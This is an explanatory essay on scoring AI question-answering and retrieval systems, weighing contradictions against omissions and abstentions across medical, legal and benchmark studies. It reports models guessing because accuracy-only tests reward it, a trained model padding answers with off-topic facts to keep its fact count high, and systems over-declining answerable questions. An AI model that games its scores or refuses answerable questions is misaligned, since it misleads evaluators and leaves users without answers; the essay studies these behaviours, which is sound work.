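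K-QA reports completeness as a percentage of Must Have statements and contradictions as a count, so comparing them requires converting the percentage to a count. GPT-4 with worked examples scored 67.7% on completeness, with 25.4 contradictions per 100 answers. GPT-3.5 with examples and retrieval scored 62.9%, with 15.4 contradictions per 100 answers. The physicians' answers contain about 4.4 Must Have statements each, so GPT-4's answers include roughly 0.21 more of these statements on average, but also 0.10 more contradictions. GPT-3.5 is therefore better if one contradiction outweighs more than about two omitted Must Have statements.

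The same calculation for all 13 systems that Manes and colleagues tested shows that only these two ever come first. GPT-4 with examples leads up to a weight of about 2, and GPT-3.5 with examples and retrieval leads from there to about 18. Above 18, a system that declined every question would beat them all. Few people would want a medical service like that, so such a weight is probably too high for these questions.

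These break-even points are approximate because the number of Must Have statements varies from answer to answer and the contradiction counts include Nice to Have statements. The two systems also differ by only about 20 contradictions over 201 answers.

The treatment of unanswered questions matters even more. GPT-3.5 declined 4% of the questions, and on the rest it scored 65.5% for completeness, with 16.1 contradictions per 100 answers. If the declined questions are excluded, GPT-4 gives only about 0.10 more essential statements per answer than GPT-3.5 and makes 0.09 more contradictions, so the break-even weight falls from two to about one. More than half of the gap in completeness came from the questions GPT-3.5 declined. The formula doesn't determine whether an open refusal is as bad as an answer that omits the same facts, so that has to be decided separately.

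### The confidence needed to answer

Many tests grade each answer as a whole. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses *k* points. If a system's answer has a probability *p* of being correct, then:

Expected score from answering = *p* − *k*(1 − *p*)

Declining always earns 0, so the system should answer only if the expected score for answering is at least 0, which means *p* ≥ *k* / (*k* + 1).

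| Penalty for a wrong answer (*k*) | Confidence needed to answer |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0% |
| 1 | 50% |
| 2 | 67% |
| 3 | 75% |
| 4 | 80% |
| 9 | 90% |

Suppose the shop's chatbot has found two versions of the returns policy and estimates a 70% chance that the current window is 30 days. If a false answer loses 1 point, answering earns an average of 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 points, so the chatbot should answer. If a false answer loses 4 points, the average is 0.7 − 1.2 = −0.5 points, so it should tell the customer it isn't sure.

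The same rule applies to each fact in a longer answer. If a contradicted key point lowers the score by *w*, the system gets the best expected score by including a fact only when its confidence is at least *w* / (*w* + 1). A shop that wanted its chatbot to state only facts it was at least 95% sure of would need to set *w* to 19.

### Why tests without penalties reward guessing

If a wrong answer and "I don't know" both score zero, a model can only gain by guessing, however low its confidence. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this is one reason models still make things up. They compare a model that admits when it is unsure with an otherwise identical one that always guesses. The guesser gets the higher accuracy score, so developers who select models by accuracy will tend to choose it.

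They trace the errors to the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. A model can learn the patterns of spelling, but it can't infer a birthday from other facts. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, they expect the model to get at least 20% of birthdays wrong after this stage. Later training could teach it to decline such questions, but nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, gave some, but its scale may put that response below a fair answer that contains hallucinations.

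Retrieval supplies some of the missing facts, but a model still has an incentive to guess whenever the search fails. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the paper, adds that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no available answer. It argues that hallucinations are still avoidable because a model can abstain.

Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty in the question, to make clear how confident a model should be before it answers. They want the most widely used benchmarks to do this, because a separate hallucination test has little influence if every other test rewards guessing.

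*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the updated version of the argument, compares two OpenAI models on the 4,326 short factual questions in a test called SimpleQA. The older o4-mini got 20.6% right and 76.8% wrong. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and 20.8% wrong, and declined to answer most of the rest. o4-mini was more accurate, but a penalty of just 0.08 points per wrong answer would put them level. When the instructions said that wrong answers carried no penalty, GPT-5-mini guessed too, and its accuracy rose to 21.8%, slightly above o4-mini's 20.2%, so its lower accuracy in the first test had come from caution rather than a lack of knowledge.

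They also tested a simple safeguard on four leading models of early 2026, all since overtaken. The model answers twice, checks whether the answers agree, and abstains if they don't. Each cell below gives the average score without and with the safeguard:

| Model | No penalty, unstated | Penalty of 1, unstated | No penalty, stated | Penalty of 1, stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
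| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

The first column shows ordinary accuracy, which the safeguard lowers for every model, so a developer who cared about that number would leave the safeguard out. With a penalty of 1, the safeguard helps every model whether or not the question mentions the penalty, so most of the incentive to use it comes from the penalty itself. Stating the penalty also helps separately, since three of the four models did clearly better without the safeguard once they knew the rule.

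The gains in the third column are weaker evidence. Where the instructions ruled out abstaining, the researchers replaced the safeguard with one that picks the better of the two answers. Those gains show that a second attempt helps a little, but not that abstaining can improve accuracy.

### Objections to stated penalties

One objection is that models don't respond enough to the penalties they are told about. Kalai and colleagues found that their four models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four had negative scores without the safeguard, worse than if they had declined every question. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) reports that models rarely abstained even under high penalties, and that explicit instructions to take their uncertainty into account made almost no difference. Scores on a very hard exam improved when the researchers,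 rather than the model, applied the optimal rule, using the model's stated confidence to decide whether it should answer.

The instructions in *Honesty over Accuracy* (2025) are easy to understand. One prompt tells the model to maximise its expected score, with 1 point for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −100 for a wrong answer. To do so, the model should answer only when it is more than 99% sure.

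This is a good objection to relying on prompts, but it doesn't refute the argument about incentives, because models can learn to abstain when their training rewards it. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) gave models credit during training for answering "I don't know". Changing the amount of credit shifted the balance between accuracy and hallucination. A moderate amount cut wrong answers considerably without a severe loss of performance, especially in larger models.

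Tangermann, in *Fixing Hallucinations Would Destroy ChatGPT, Expert Finds*, reports a commercial objection from Wei Xing, a lecturer at the University of Sheffield, who thinks AI companies have little economic incentive to fix hallucinations. That may be true for a general chatbot whose users expect an answer to everything. But a company that buys a retrieval system for its own documents has more reason to pay for one that indicates when the documents don't contain the answer.

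Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that people rarely state a confidence threshold when they ask a real question. A customer asking about returns won't specify a penalty for a wrong answer, so the chatbot or its operator has to judge the stakes. A test that doesn't state the penalty is closer to that situation.

The scheme also works poorly for long answers. The 2025 paper suggests counting a response with any falsehood as an error, though it adds that degrees of hallucination would be more natural. Under this rule, answer A is as bad as an answer that gets all five key points wrong. A retrieval system that usually writes several sentences needs a penalty for each false claim.

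### A test of three commercial products

*Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) applied a penalty of 4 in grading three commercial retrieval products, sold by CustomGPT.ai, OpenAI and Google. All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai. They gave each product the same 1,000 documents and asked it 1,000 short factual questions, three times each. Three judge models from different companies graded the answers with the product names hidden, and all three agreed on 98.9% of them.

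The researchers had collected one document for each question, but 18 of the documents turned out not to contain the answer. They kept these questions as "canaries", meaning questions that a system relying on its documents should decline. Any answer to a canary cost 4 points, even if it was true. The ranges in brackets are 95% confidence intervals:

| System | Score with *k* = 4 | Correct | Declined | Correct when answering | Canaries answered |
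|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.862 (0.816–0.903) | 94.8% | 3.3% | 98.0% (97.5–98.5) | 22.2% (13.2–34.9) |
| Gemini | 0.793 (0.730–0.853) | 96.8% | 0.2% | 97.0% (96.3–97.5) | 98.1% (90.2–99.7) |
| CustomGPT.ai | 0.767 (0.717–0.812) | 86.6% | 11.1% | 97.5% (96.8–98.0) | 16.7% (9.0–28.7) |
| No retrieval | −1.933 (−2.066 to −1.797) | 28.6% | 16.0% | 34.0% | Exempt |

The three products were about equally accurate when they answered, and differed mainly in how often they did. Gemini had the highest accuracy, but OpenAI overtook it once wrong answers and canaries carried a penalty. OpenAI's lead narrowly missed the researchers' threshold for statistical significance, and the gap between Gemini and CustomGPT.ai could easily be due to chance. The model without retrieval would have scored far better by declining every question.

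Do Rosario and colleagues also recalculated the scores with other penalties:

| System | *k* = 1 | *k* = 2 | *k* = 4 | *k* = 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 0.925 | 0.904 | 0.862 | 0.757 |
| Gemini | 0.916 | 0.875 | 0.793 | 0.588 |
| CustomGPT.ai | 0.840 | 0.815 | 0.767 | 0.645 |

CustomGPT.ai overtakes Gemini at a penalty of about 5.6, but this figure depends heavily on counting true answers to the canaries as wrong. Gemini answered 53 of its 54 canary trials, and 33 of those answers were true. If those 33 counted as correct, CustomGPT.ai would overtake Gemini only at a penalty of roughly 14, and Gemini would also lead OpenAI at a penalty of 1.

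Whether the canary rule is fair depends on what the buyer wants. It suits a buyer who wants answers only from the documents, but one who cares only about the truth can apply the confidence rule instead. Of the canaries Gemini answered, it got 33 right (62%) and 20 wrong, so its guesses raised its score at any penalty below 33/20, or 1.65. At a penalty of 4, they gained 33 points and lost 80. The researchers expect such guesses to do worse on private documents, because a model has learned nothing about them in training, but they did not test this.

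CustomGPT.ai's caution would also have left customers without answers that the company had on file. It declined about 330 times, and 289 of those refusals were on questions whose answers were in the documents. In 258 of the 289 cases, its search had returned no sources, so declining was sensible.

The conflict of interest is less worrying because the researchers' own product came last of the three at their chosen penalty and they released their records. The prompts are a bigger problem. The researchers instructed OpenAI's and Google's products to decline when the documents had no answer, but they didn't instruct CustomGPT.ai's, because its platform doesn't accept such instructions with each question. CustomGPT.ai's product still declined most often. The researchers didn't include the penalty in any product's instructions. The ranking applies to these prompts, and a different instruction might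 have changed it.

Eighteen canaries is also a very small sample. Asking each one three times gives 54 trials, but repeated answers to the same question are usually alike, so the intervals understate the uncertainty. The difference between Gemini and the other two is large enough to remain clear despite this. The difference between OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai is a single canary, four against three.

### AA-Omniscience

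Artificial Analysis, which compares AI models, runs a much larger test that gives credit for caution. It measures what models know without retrieval or other tools, so its results don't show how well they would answer from documents. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced the test with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. The current version has 3,000. According to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the company removed questions that had become too easy or that it had already published, and added new ones. Scores from the two versions are not comparable.

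A judge model marks each answer as correct, incorrect, partial or not attempted. The net score, which runs from −100 to 100, adds points for correct answers, subtracts them for incorrect ones and gives none for abstentions. A model with as many wrong answers as right ones scores 0. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 1, the same size as the credit for a right one, so a model gains on average by answering whenever its confidence is above 50%.

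Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* lists Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%, so its net score implies that it answered about 22% of the questions incorrectly. Carbon's published figures imply that it got about 59% right and 5% wrong. Fable 5.1 would rank above Carbon only if each wrong answer cancelled less than about half a correct one. If each wrong answer cancelled four correct ones, Carbon would score about 40 and Fable 5.1 about −20.

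The test's hallucination rate is easy to misread because it is the share of incorrect answers among responses that were not correct, rather than among all responses. Fable 5.1's rate works out at about 69%, although only 22% of all its responses were wrong. Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest rate, at 4%, but is not among the top three on the net score, so it cannot have answered more than about 48% of the questions correctly.

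Artificial Analysis weights the same results differently in its overall Intelligence Index. Accuracy contributes up to 10 points out of 100, and 1 minus the hallucination rate contributes up to 5. A model that declined every question would score 5 points, all from the hallucination component. A model that answered every question would get no points from that component, so it would have to be right half the time to match that score.

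### Who should set the weight

The developers of a general benchmark can't know how much harm a wrong answer will do. Kalai and colleagues point out that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than misstating how much weight an elevator can carry. For the elevator, an overestimate is worse than an underestimate. They consider a net score's 50% threshold better than none, but not suitable everywhere. OpenAI's published rules for its models rank a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, which is consistent with any penalty above zero for a wrong answer.

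Kalai and colleagues (2025) conclude that a penalty based on real harm would be ideal but impractical, because it varies with the question, the application and the users. They would accept a somewhat arbitrary threshold if the question states it. This works for comparing models, since a good model should adapt to any threshold. A company choosing a chatbot still has to decide which threshold fits its customers.

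CJR's *Journalists Need Their Own Benchmark Tests for AI Tools* (2025) argues that users should set their own standards, because the tests AI companies use don't measure what matters in a newsroom. The same reasoning applies to a hospital, a shop or a vendor, although a vendor could choose a penalty that favours the way its own product tends to answer. The penalty CustomGPT.ai's researchers chose did not rank their product first.

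The shop could estimate the weight from its own costs. For example, an omission might cost it $6 in staff time when a customer phones to ask about the missing rule, and a contradiction might cost it $30 in complaints and lost goodwill when a customer relies on a false rule. A contradiction would then be as bad as five omissions. Since a contradiction lowers the score by 1 + *w* and an omission lowers it by 1, *w* should be 4. With that weight, the shop should choose B over A and have almost no preference between A and D. This estimate leaves out customers' losses, which a consumer organisation would probably want to include.

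Evaluators can publish the numbers of correct, missing and contradicted key points so that readers can apply their own weights without repeating the test.

### When an omission is as dangerous as an error

A single weight also treats all omissions as equally harmful, whereas K-QA's doctors classed a drug's contraindications, the circumstances in which a patient should not take it, as Must Have information. Leaving out a contraindication can do as much damage as getting it wrong, because a patient who reads about the dose and the benefits may take the absence of a warning to mean there is no danger.

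In K-QA, the model's statement that Buspar and Zoloft have no major interaction may have come from the same mistake. Manes and colleagues suggest that public medical sources had left out the interaction and that the model treated its absence as evidence that the combination was safe. If the model had recommended both drugs without mentioning interactions, the error would have counted as an omission, but the patient could have come to the same harm.

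The returns policy has a milder version of this problem, since omitting the software rule can cost a customer far more than omitting free shipping. Suppose the shop decides that omitting the software rule is as bad as contradicting it. B's score then falls from 0.6 to 0.6 − 0.2*w*, while A's stays at 0.8 − 0.2*w* because A states the rule correctly. A now scores higher than B at every weight, even though only A contains a false statement.

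Manes and colleagues' general formula gives each statement its own weight, and it could account for this if evaluators also applied it to omissions. Someone would have to mark which omissions are dangerous, as the doctors did when they chose the Must Have statements.

Admitting ignorance is safer than leaving out a rule without saying so. D also leaves out the software rule, but a customer who reads "I don't know" has a reason to look it up. A better answer would give the rules the chatbot can confirm and say that it could not confirm whether the shop accepts opened software. That admission would add nothing to most of these scores, because the answer still doesn't state the rule.

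## Whether hallucination and completeness rise and fall together

The penalty weight affects a ranking only if one system has fewer contradictions and another is more complete. Reporting one number would lose little if the same system usually led on both measures, as GPT-4o did in RAGEval's English results. But there are clear exceptions. The TREC run with the best support, for example, left out nearly all the vital key points. The most useful evidence comes from studies that graded the same answers for both errors and omissions, especially those that also looked for causes.

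### Adding retrieval to medical answers

Kim and colleagues graded the same medical answers for accuracy and completeness, and found that retrieval made both slightly worse. Eighteen medical professionals made 80,502 judgements about 800 answers from GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-8B, half of them written with retrieval. Nine of the professionals judged the passages and citations, and the other nine, all medical residents or clinical fellows, judged the answers.

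An expert marked a statement false if it contradicted the reference answer, conflicted with medical knowledge or was implausible or unverifiable. Completeness depended on K-QA's Must Have statements for the patients' questions and on equivalent ones that GPT-4o chose for the exam questions. Kim and colleagues calculated both measures for single statements and for whole answers. The table shows how many percentage points each one changed when they added retrieval:

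| Measure | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Answers with no false statement | −6.0 (from 68.0) | −1.0 (from 39.5) |
| Statements that were true | −1.6 | −1.9 |
| Answers covering every Must Have statement | −2.5 | −2.5 |
| Must Have statements covered | −0.4 | −5.4 |

All eight changes are negative, so a combined score would have correctly shown that this kind of retrieval made the answers worse, but not that GPT-4o mainly lost accuracy while Llama mainly lost coverage. The changes are also small. With 200 answers per set-up, a change of 2.5 points is five answers and a change of one point is two. A separate breakdown by question type is hard to reconcile with these totals, because it puts GPT-4o's loss of completeness at about 8% for patients' questions and 3% for exam questions.

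The experts agreed less on truth (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.51, where 1 is perfect) than on coverage (0.74). This matters less for comparing answers with and without retrieval, because the same expert judged all four answers to a question, and a strict grader would have been equally strict with each.

The results depended on the evidence. When GPT-4o cited a relevant passage, 97.1% of its statements were true, compared with 95.2% when it cited an irrelevant one. Llama was much more sensitive, with 93.8% and 85.5%. Completeness also varied with what the retriever found and what the model cited. The figures are the percentages of Must Have statements covered, without and with retrieval:

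| Evidence for the Must Have statement | GPT-4o | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| A passage supports it and the model cited that passage | 68.2 → 71.7 | 50.5 → 56.9 |
| A passage supports it but the model did not cite it | 65.3 → 60.6 | 57.2 → 56.0 |
| No passage supports it | 64.2 → 62.1 | 51.3 → 44.8 |

The first row probably exaggerates the benefit of good evidence. Models usually cite a passage because they are stating something from it, so this group contains facts they were already likely to mention. The second row is more surprising because GPT-4o covered fewer of these facts with retrieval than without, even though it was given the supporting passages. Kim and colleagues suspect that other passages distracted it.

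Their examples show how one bad passage can cause both an error and an omission. When a patient asked whether poison ivy is contagious between people, the retriever found pages about the comic-book character Poison Ivy, and Llama described her instead of the plant. When asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models followed the retrieved passages and discussed the length of the flu season instead of the illness.

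Kim and colleagues then trained a filter to remove irrelevant passages and had the model rewrite each question before the search. Together, these raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12 points on one set of multiple-choice medical questions. GPT-4o gained up to 6.6 points on the hardest set but nothing on three easier ones. Scoring was based only on which option the model chose, so these results do not show whether the longer answers became both more accurate and more complete. The main comparison also did not adjust for answer length or abstention.

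### Commercial legal research tools

In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues (2025) compared three legal research tools whose makers had advertised retrieval as a remedy for hallucination. They wrote or collected 202 questions and registered them publicly before the test, so they could not pick questions the tools were known to fail. The questions covered general research, recent or local law, and simple facts about cases, and some contained false premises that a good answer should correct.

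The researchers graded the answers by hand. As Magesh and colleagues define the labels, an answer is correct if it is accurate and relevant, and incorrect if it contains any false information. Declining to answer or giving an irrelevant reply is a refusal. They then checked the citations in the correct answers. An answer is grounded if valid sources support its main points, misgrounded if it cites sources that do not support them, and ungrounded if it gives no citations for them. These labels combine into three outcomes:

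- **Accurate:** correct and grounded.
- **Incomplete:** a refusal, or correct but ungrounded.
- **Hallucinated:** incorrect, or correct but misgrounded.

An answer that cites a real case can still contain a hallucination. When asked for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, Lexis+ AI linked to a real case that another judge had decided. A second grader who saw only the written grading rules agreed with the first on 85.4% of a sample of 48 outcomes (Cohen's kappa of 0.77).

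The table gives the results in per cent. The fourth column leaves out incomplete answers and shows what share of the rest were hallucinated, calculated from the rounded figures:

| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, excluding incomplete | Words per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65 | 18 | 17 | 21 | 219 |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42 | 25 | 33 | 44 | 350 |
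| Ask Practical Law AI | 20 | 62 | about 18 | about 47 | 175 |

Lexis+ AI beat Westlaw on both hallucination and completeness. If every comparison came out that way, a single number would be adequate. But Ask Practical Law AI had almost the same hallucination rate as Lexis+ AI while giving less than a third as many accurate answers. It searches only practice guides written by its own lawyers, not the full body of case law, so it often gave no answer. When it did answer, it was wrong about as often as Westlaw, so its overall hallucination rate made it look much safer than it was.

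Magesh and colleagues use "incomplete" for responses that don't answer the question or don't cite a source, not for answers that leave out a key point. They count a partly correct answer as correct, so answer B from the shop's chatbot would be accurate if it cited the returns policy, despite its two omissions. Their comparison of errors with incomplete responses therefore provides little evidence about omissions within an answer.

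The tested tools are also old. The researchers ran their questions between March and May 2024, and LLRX's *“Hallucinations” by West & Lexis AI?* points out that LexisNexis released Protégé in January 2025 and Westlaw released CoCounsel that August. *Benchmarking Legal RAG* (Afane, Ouyang and Hariri, 2026) later tested both companies' tools for surveying statutes across many jurisdictions. Westlaw AI was 58% accurate and Lexis+ AI was 64% accurate, both below a standard retrieval system. Afane and colleagues found both misread exceptions and missed provisions, but the accuracy figures combine the two kinds of error.

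Vals AI (2025), a company that tests AI products, compared three smaller legal products and ChatGPT with lawyers on 200 questions. Accuracy counted for 50% of the total score and good citations for 40%. According to LawSites' *Vals AI's Latest Benchmark Finds Legal and General AI Now Outperform Lawyers* (2025), all four products scored within four points of each other. They may still have made different kinds of mistakes. The market leaders did not take part, as Legal IT Insider's *Vals AI’s benchmarking report for legal research is out* notes, so the test does not update the results for Westlaw or LexisNexis.

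### Better evidence

At least three things can change the relationship between errors and omissions. Of these, only better retrieval reliably reduces both. If the shop's retriever starts finding the whole returns policy, the chatbot can correct answer A's deadline and add the rules missing from B. If the shop tells the chatbot to state only what it is sure of, the chatbot may drop the false deadline but also some true rules. If the shop asks for longer answers, the chatbot may add the software rule but also invent a voucher.

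The simplest example is RAGEval's test with different numbers of passages, in which extra passages reduced both hallucination and incompleteness. Newer results come from agents, systems that decide what to search for and can search many times before answering.

Drozdov, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Legal Research Bench*, gave 13 models released between February and June 2026 a set of 413 legal questions. Practising lawyers wrote the questions, reference answers and grading criteria, of which there were 9.4 per question on average. An answer passed only if it met every criterion and all its cited sources checked out. Drozdov and colleagues also calculated partial credit, the share of the criteria met, with more weight on the important ones. They then repeated the test without search tools, allowing one attempt. The table gives the results for four of the models, in per cent:

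| Model | Passed, with tools | Passed, without tools | Partial credit, with tools | Partial credit, without tools | Steps with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 42.9 | 8.7 | 85.4 | 63.0 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.0 | 6.8 | 83.4 | 57.9 | 58.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 20.8 | 6.5 | 75.4 | 60.8 | 20.7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 15.5 | 2.9 | 75.3 | 48.4 | 99.6 |

Search improved both scores for every model, by an average of 22.5 points in pass rate and 25.6 points in partial credit. But searching more often did not help in itself. Claude Opus 4.8 took the fewest steps and passed the most questions, while Kimi K2.6 took almost 100 steps per question and passed 15.5%. Records of individual questions suggest that the stronger agents spent their time reading and checking sources instead of repeating searches.

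Most of the remaining failures involved missing content. Across all models, 29.5% of the answers missed at least one of the most important criteria. Another 4.3% met every criterion but cited a web address that was invalid or did not lead to the claimed source. The average pass rate was about 27%, so roughly one in seven answers that met every criterion still failed because of a bad source.

The comparison with and without tools does not fully isolate the effect of retrieval, because the tools also let a model work in many steps. The pass rate also correlated with answer length, so part of the gain may have come from writing more. An extra false claim, like answer C's voucher, may go unpenalized if it conflicts with no criterion and has no bad citation.

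### Caution

A more cautious system usually makes fewer false statements but also leaves out some true ones. This happened with K-QA's models when they were instructed to decline questions that the passages did not answer. Researchers have since trained models to avoid false claims and measured how much information the answers lost.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, trained Llama-3.1-8B to answer open questions without retrieval. They first had the model write ten answers to each training question. An automatic checker split each answer into claims and searched the web for evidence, and they then trained the model to imitate the answer with the highest precision, meaning the highest share of supported claims.

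This raised precision by 10.9 points but cut the number of supported facts per answer by about a quarter. The model probably learned to write less because short answers with a few safe facts tend to have the highest precision.

They then tried two further kinds of training. One showed the model pairs of answers, a more precise one and a less precise one, with lengths that differed by no more than 10%. This kept the model from learning simply that shorter is better. The other had the model write new answers during training and gave each one a reward:

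Reward = *F* / (*T* + 1) + *λ* log(1 + *F*) + *μP*

*F* is the number of supported claims and *T* the number of all claims, so the first term rewards precision. The second rewards detail, with each extra fact adding less than the one before. *P* is 1 if a judge model prefers the answer to one by the original model, and 0 otherwise. The weights *λ* and *μ* determine how much detail and relevance count. The main version set *λ* to 0 and *μ* to 0.1, so it rewarded precision and relevance only. The table shows averages over six test sets:

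| Training | Precision (%) | Supported facts per answer | Preferred to the original model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0 | 23.5 | – |
| Imitating the most precise answers | 55.9 | 17.5 | 51.0 |
| The same, then pairs of similar length | 67.8 | 25.7 | 37.8 |
| The same imitation, then the reward | 68.1 | 29.0 | 54.4 |

The last version was more precise than the original model and also gave 23% more supported facts, so the trade between precision and completeness is avoidable. The last column matters because, in the third row, matching the lengths restored the number of facts, but the judge preferred the original model's answers most of the time.

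A model can keep its fact count high by changing the subject. In an early experiment, Chen and colleagues asked a model who Leon Wildes was. The answer identified him as an immigration attorney, included a disclaimer that the model had few details, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law. Both precision and the number of supported facts would be high, although the answer contains almost nothing about him. Measuring completeness against a list of key points would detect this, but Chen and colleagues did not use such a list. They also used only automatic graders, without human checks.

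The measures can also move in different directions without any training for caution. QwQ-32B, an older reasoning model that works through a problem at length before answering, was less precise than the ordinary model it was paired with (38.3% against 51.4%) but gave more supported facts (27.3 against 21.9). DeepSeek-R1, also an older reasoning model, was worse than DeepSeek-V3 on both measures.

*Factuality on Demand* (2026) distinguishes caution from improvement more directly. The researchers trained a model to accept a setting that specifies how factual its answer must be. They made the training examples by removing only as many of the least certain details from answers as each setting required. Raising the setting makes answers more factual but less informative, so the results at different settings form a curve. A more cautious system moves along this curve, while a better system has a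 higher curve because it gives more information at the same level of factuality.

The training raised the curve, but only slightly above that of a simpler method that filters out uncertain content, and the advantage was clear only at high levels of factuality. Even at the strictest setting, only 23.6% of the answers were made up entirely of facts the checker could verify, though the comparison methods produced no such answers.

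### Answer length

Longer answers have room for more key points, but each extra claim is another chance to be wrong. If a share *e* of a system's claims are false and its answers contain *n* claims, then, assuming that errors are independent:

Chance of at least one false claim = 1 − (1 − *e*)^*n*

If each claim has a 3% chance of being wrong, an answer with seven claims has a 19% chance of containing an error, and one with 14 claims has a 35% chance. A system that gives the longer answers is no less accurate per claim, but it will score much worse with a grader who counts answers with any error.

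Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026), in *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, report almost exactly this pattern. They combined four models with two retrievers, BM25, which matches keywords, and E5, which matches meaning. The table shows some of the results for 149 questions about the EU's data protection law. A hallucinated claim is one that is either unsupported or contradicted:

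| System | Claims per answer | Hallucinated claims (%) | Answers with a hallucinated claim (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with E5 | 6.9 | 3.0 | 20.1 |
| GPT-4 with BM25 | 13.5 | 2.9 | 30.9 |
| GPT-5 with E5 | 9.5 | 5.6 | 36.2 |
| GPT-5 with BM25 | 17.9 | 1.5 | 20.1 |

The same share of GPT-4's claims were hallucinated with both retrievers. But its answers were about twice as long with BM25, and 1.5 times as many of them contained a hallucination. GPT-5's results show that better evidence can outweigh the effect of length. Its answers were also nearly twice as long with BM25, but a much smaller share of its claims were hallucinated, so fewer answers contained a hallucination.

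Unlike the rate per answer, the rate per claim controls for length. Neither rate measures completeness, and the number of claims is only a rough guide to how much of the required information an answer contains. Das and colleagues also give stricter rates that count only contradicted claims. These should never be higher than the broader rates, but for GPT-5 with BM25 on a set of civil law questions, 16.6% of answers had a contradicted claim and only 8.3% had a hallucinated claim of any kind. The two sets of rates probably come from different checks, so subtracting one from the other would not give the number of merely unsupported claims.

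In their comparison of legal research tools, Magesh and colleagues note that Westlaw's longer answers gave it more opportunities to make a mistake, but they did not adjust for length. The same formula can make that adjustment if every word is assumed to carry the same independent risk. With incomplete answers excluded, cutting Westlaw's answers from 350 words to Lexis+ AI's 219 would reduce its hallucination rate from 44% to about 30%, still higher than Lexis+ AI's 21%. Length cannot explain the result for Ask Practical Law AI, which wrote the shortest answers but had a hallucination rate no lower than Westlaw's on the same measure.

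Length can also make each claim less reliable. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*, Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in controlled experiments that longer answers had lower precision, mainly because a model gradually runs out of facts it knows well. They also tested whether early mistakes lead to later ones and whether models handle long texts poorly, but these explanations mattered less. Retrieval could weaken this effect by supplying more facts, which may be why GPT-5's longest answers in the legal test were also its most accurate.

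When Chen and colleagues rewarded detail more strongly by raising *λ* from 0 to 0.1, the average number of supported facts per answer rose from 29.0 to 44.2, and unsupported claims rose from 10.8 to 17.0. Precision hardly changed, falling from 68.1% to 67.0%. The judge preferred the longer answers less often, which suggests that some of the extra facts were irrelevant.

Long reports by research agents vary just as much. *DeepResearchEval* (2026) checked the statements in reports from nine systems and suggested that there may be a trade-off between accuracy and the number of statements. The table shows the average results per report for five of them. The checker could not settle the remaining statements:

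| System | Statements | Correct | Wrong | Share correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro Deep Research | 87.0 | 66.7 | 4.2 | 76.6 |
| DeepSeek Deep Research | 25.1 | 19.2 | 1.8 | 76.4 |
| OpenAI Deep Research | 46.0 | 35.0 | 2.7 | 76.2 |
| Doubao Deep Research | 80.8 | 56.1 | 7.4 | 69.5 |
| Perplexity Deep Research | 61.3 | 36.2 | 9.1 | 58.9 |

These systems provide weak evidence of a trade-off. Gemini made the most statements and had the highest share correct. Across eight of the nine systems, the correlation between the two measures is only about −0.1. Without Gemini it is about −0.5, so the result depends heavily on one system. Comparing products also cannot show what would happen if any one of them wrote more.

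A count of correct statements does not show whether a report covers what its reader needed, so *DRBench Pro* (2026) treats accuracy and coverage separately. It measures coverage by how many lines of research a report takes up and how far it follows each one. Accuracy may be harder than coverage for systems that write such reports. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a test of 100 tasks based on real use of Perplexity, in which systems were weakest on factual accuracy and citation quality. The best system scored 68% and 65% on these measures. In *Legal Research Bench*, by contrast, missing content caused most of the failures, although its criteria were better suited to finding omissions than extra false claims.

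Almost the same share of statements was correct in Gemini's and DeepSeek's reports, but Gemini's contained three times as many correct statements and more than twice as many wrong ones. Someone who will check every statement might prefer Gemini's longer reports, while someone who will rely on the reports without checking them might prefer DeepSeek's.

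## Whether graders can tell a contradiction from an omission

Separate scores for contradictions and omissions are useful only if the grader labels each one correctly. Suppose answer A gives 60 days instead of 30, and a judge model marks the 30-day rule as omitted rather than contradicted. A's completeness does not change, but a shop with a penalty weight of 4 would give A a combined score of 0.8 instead of 0. A grader can therefore measure completeness accurately and still be badly wrong about hallucination.

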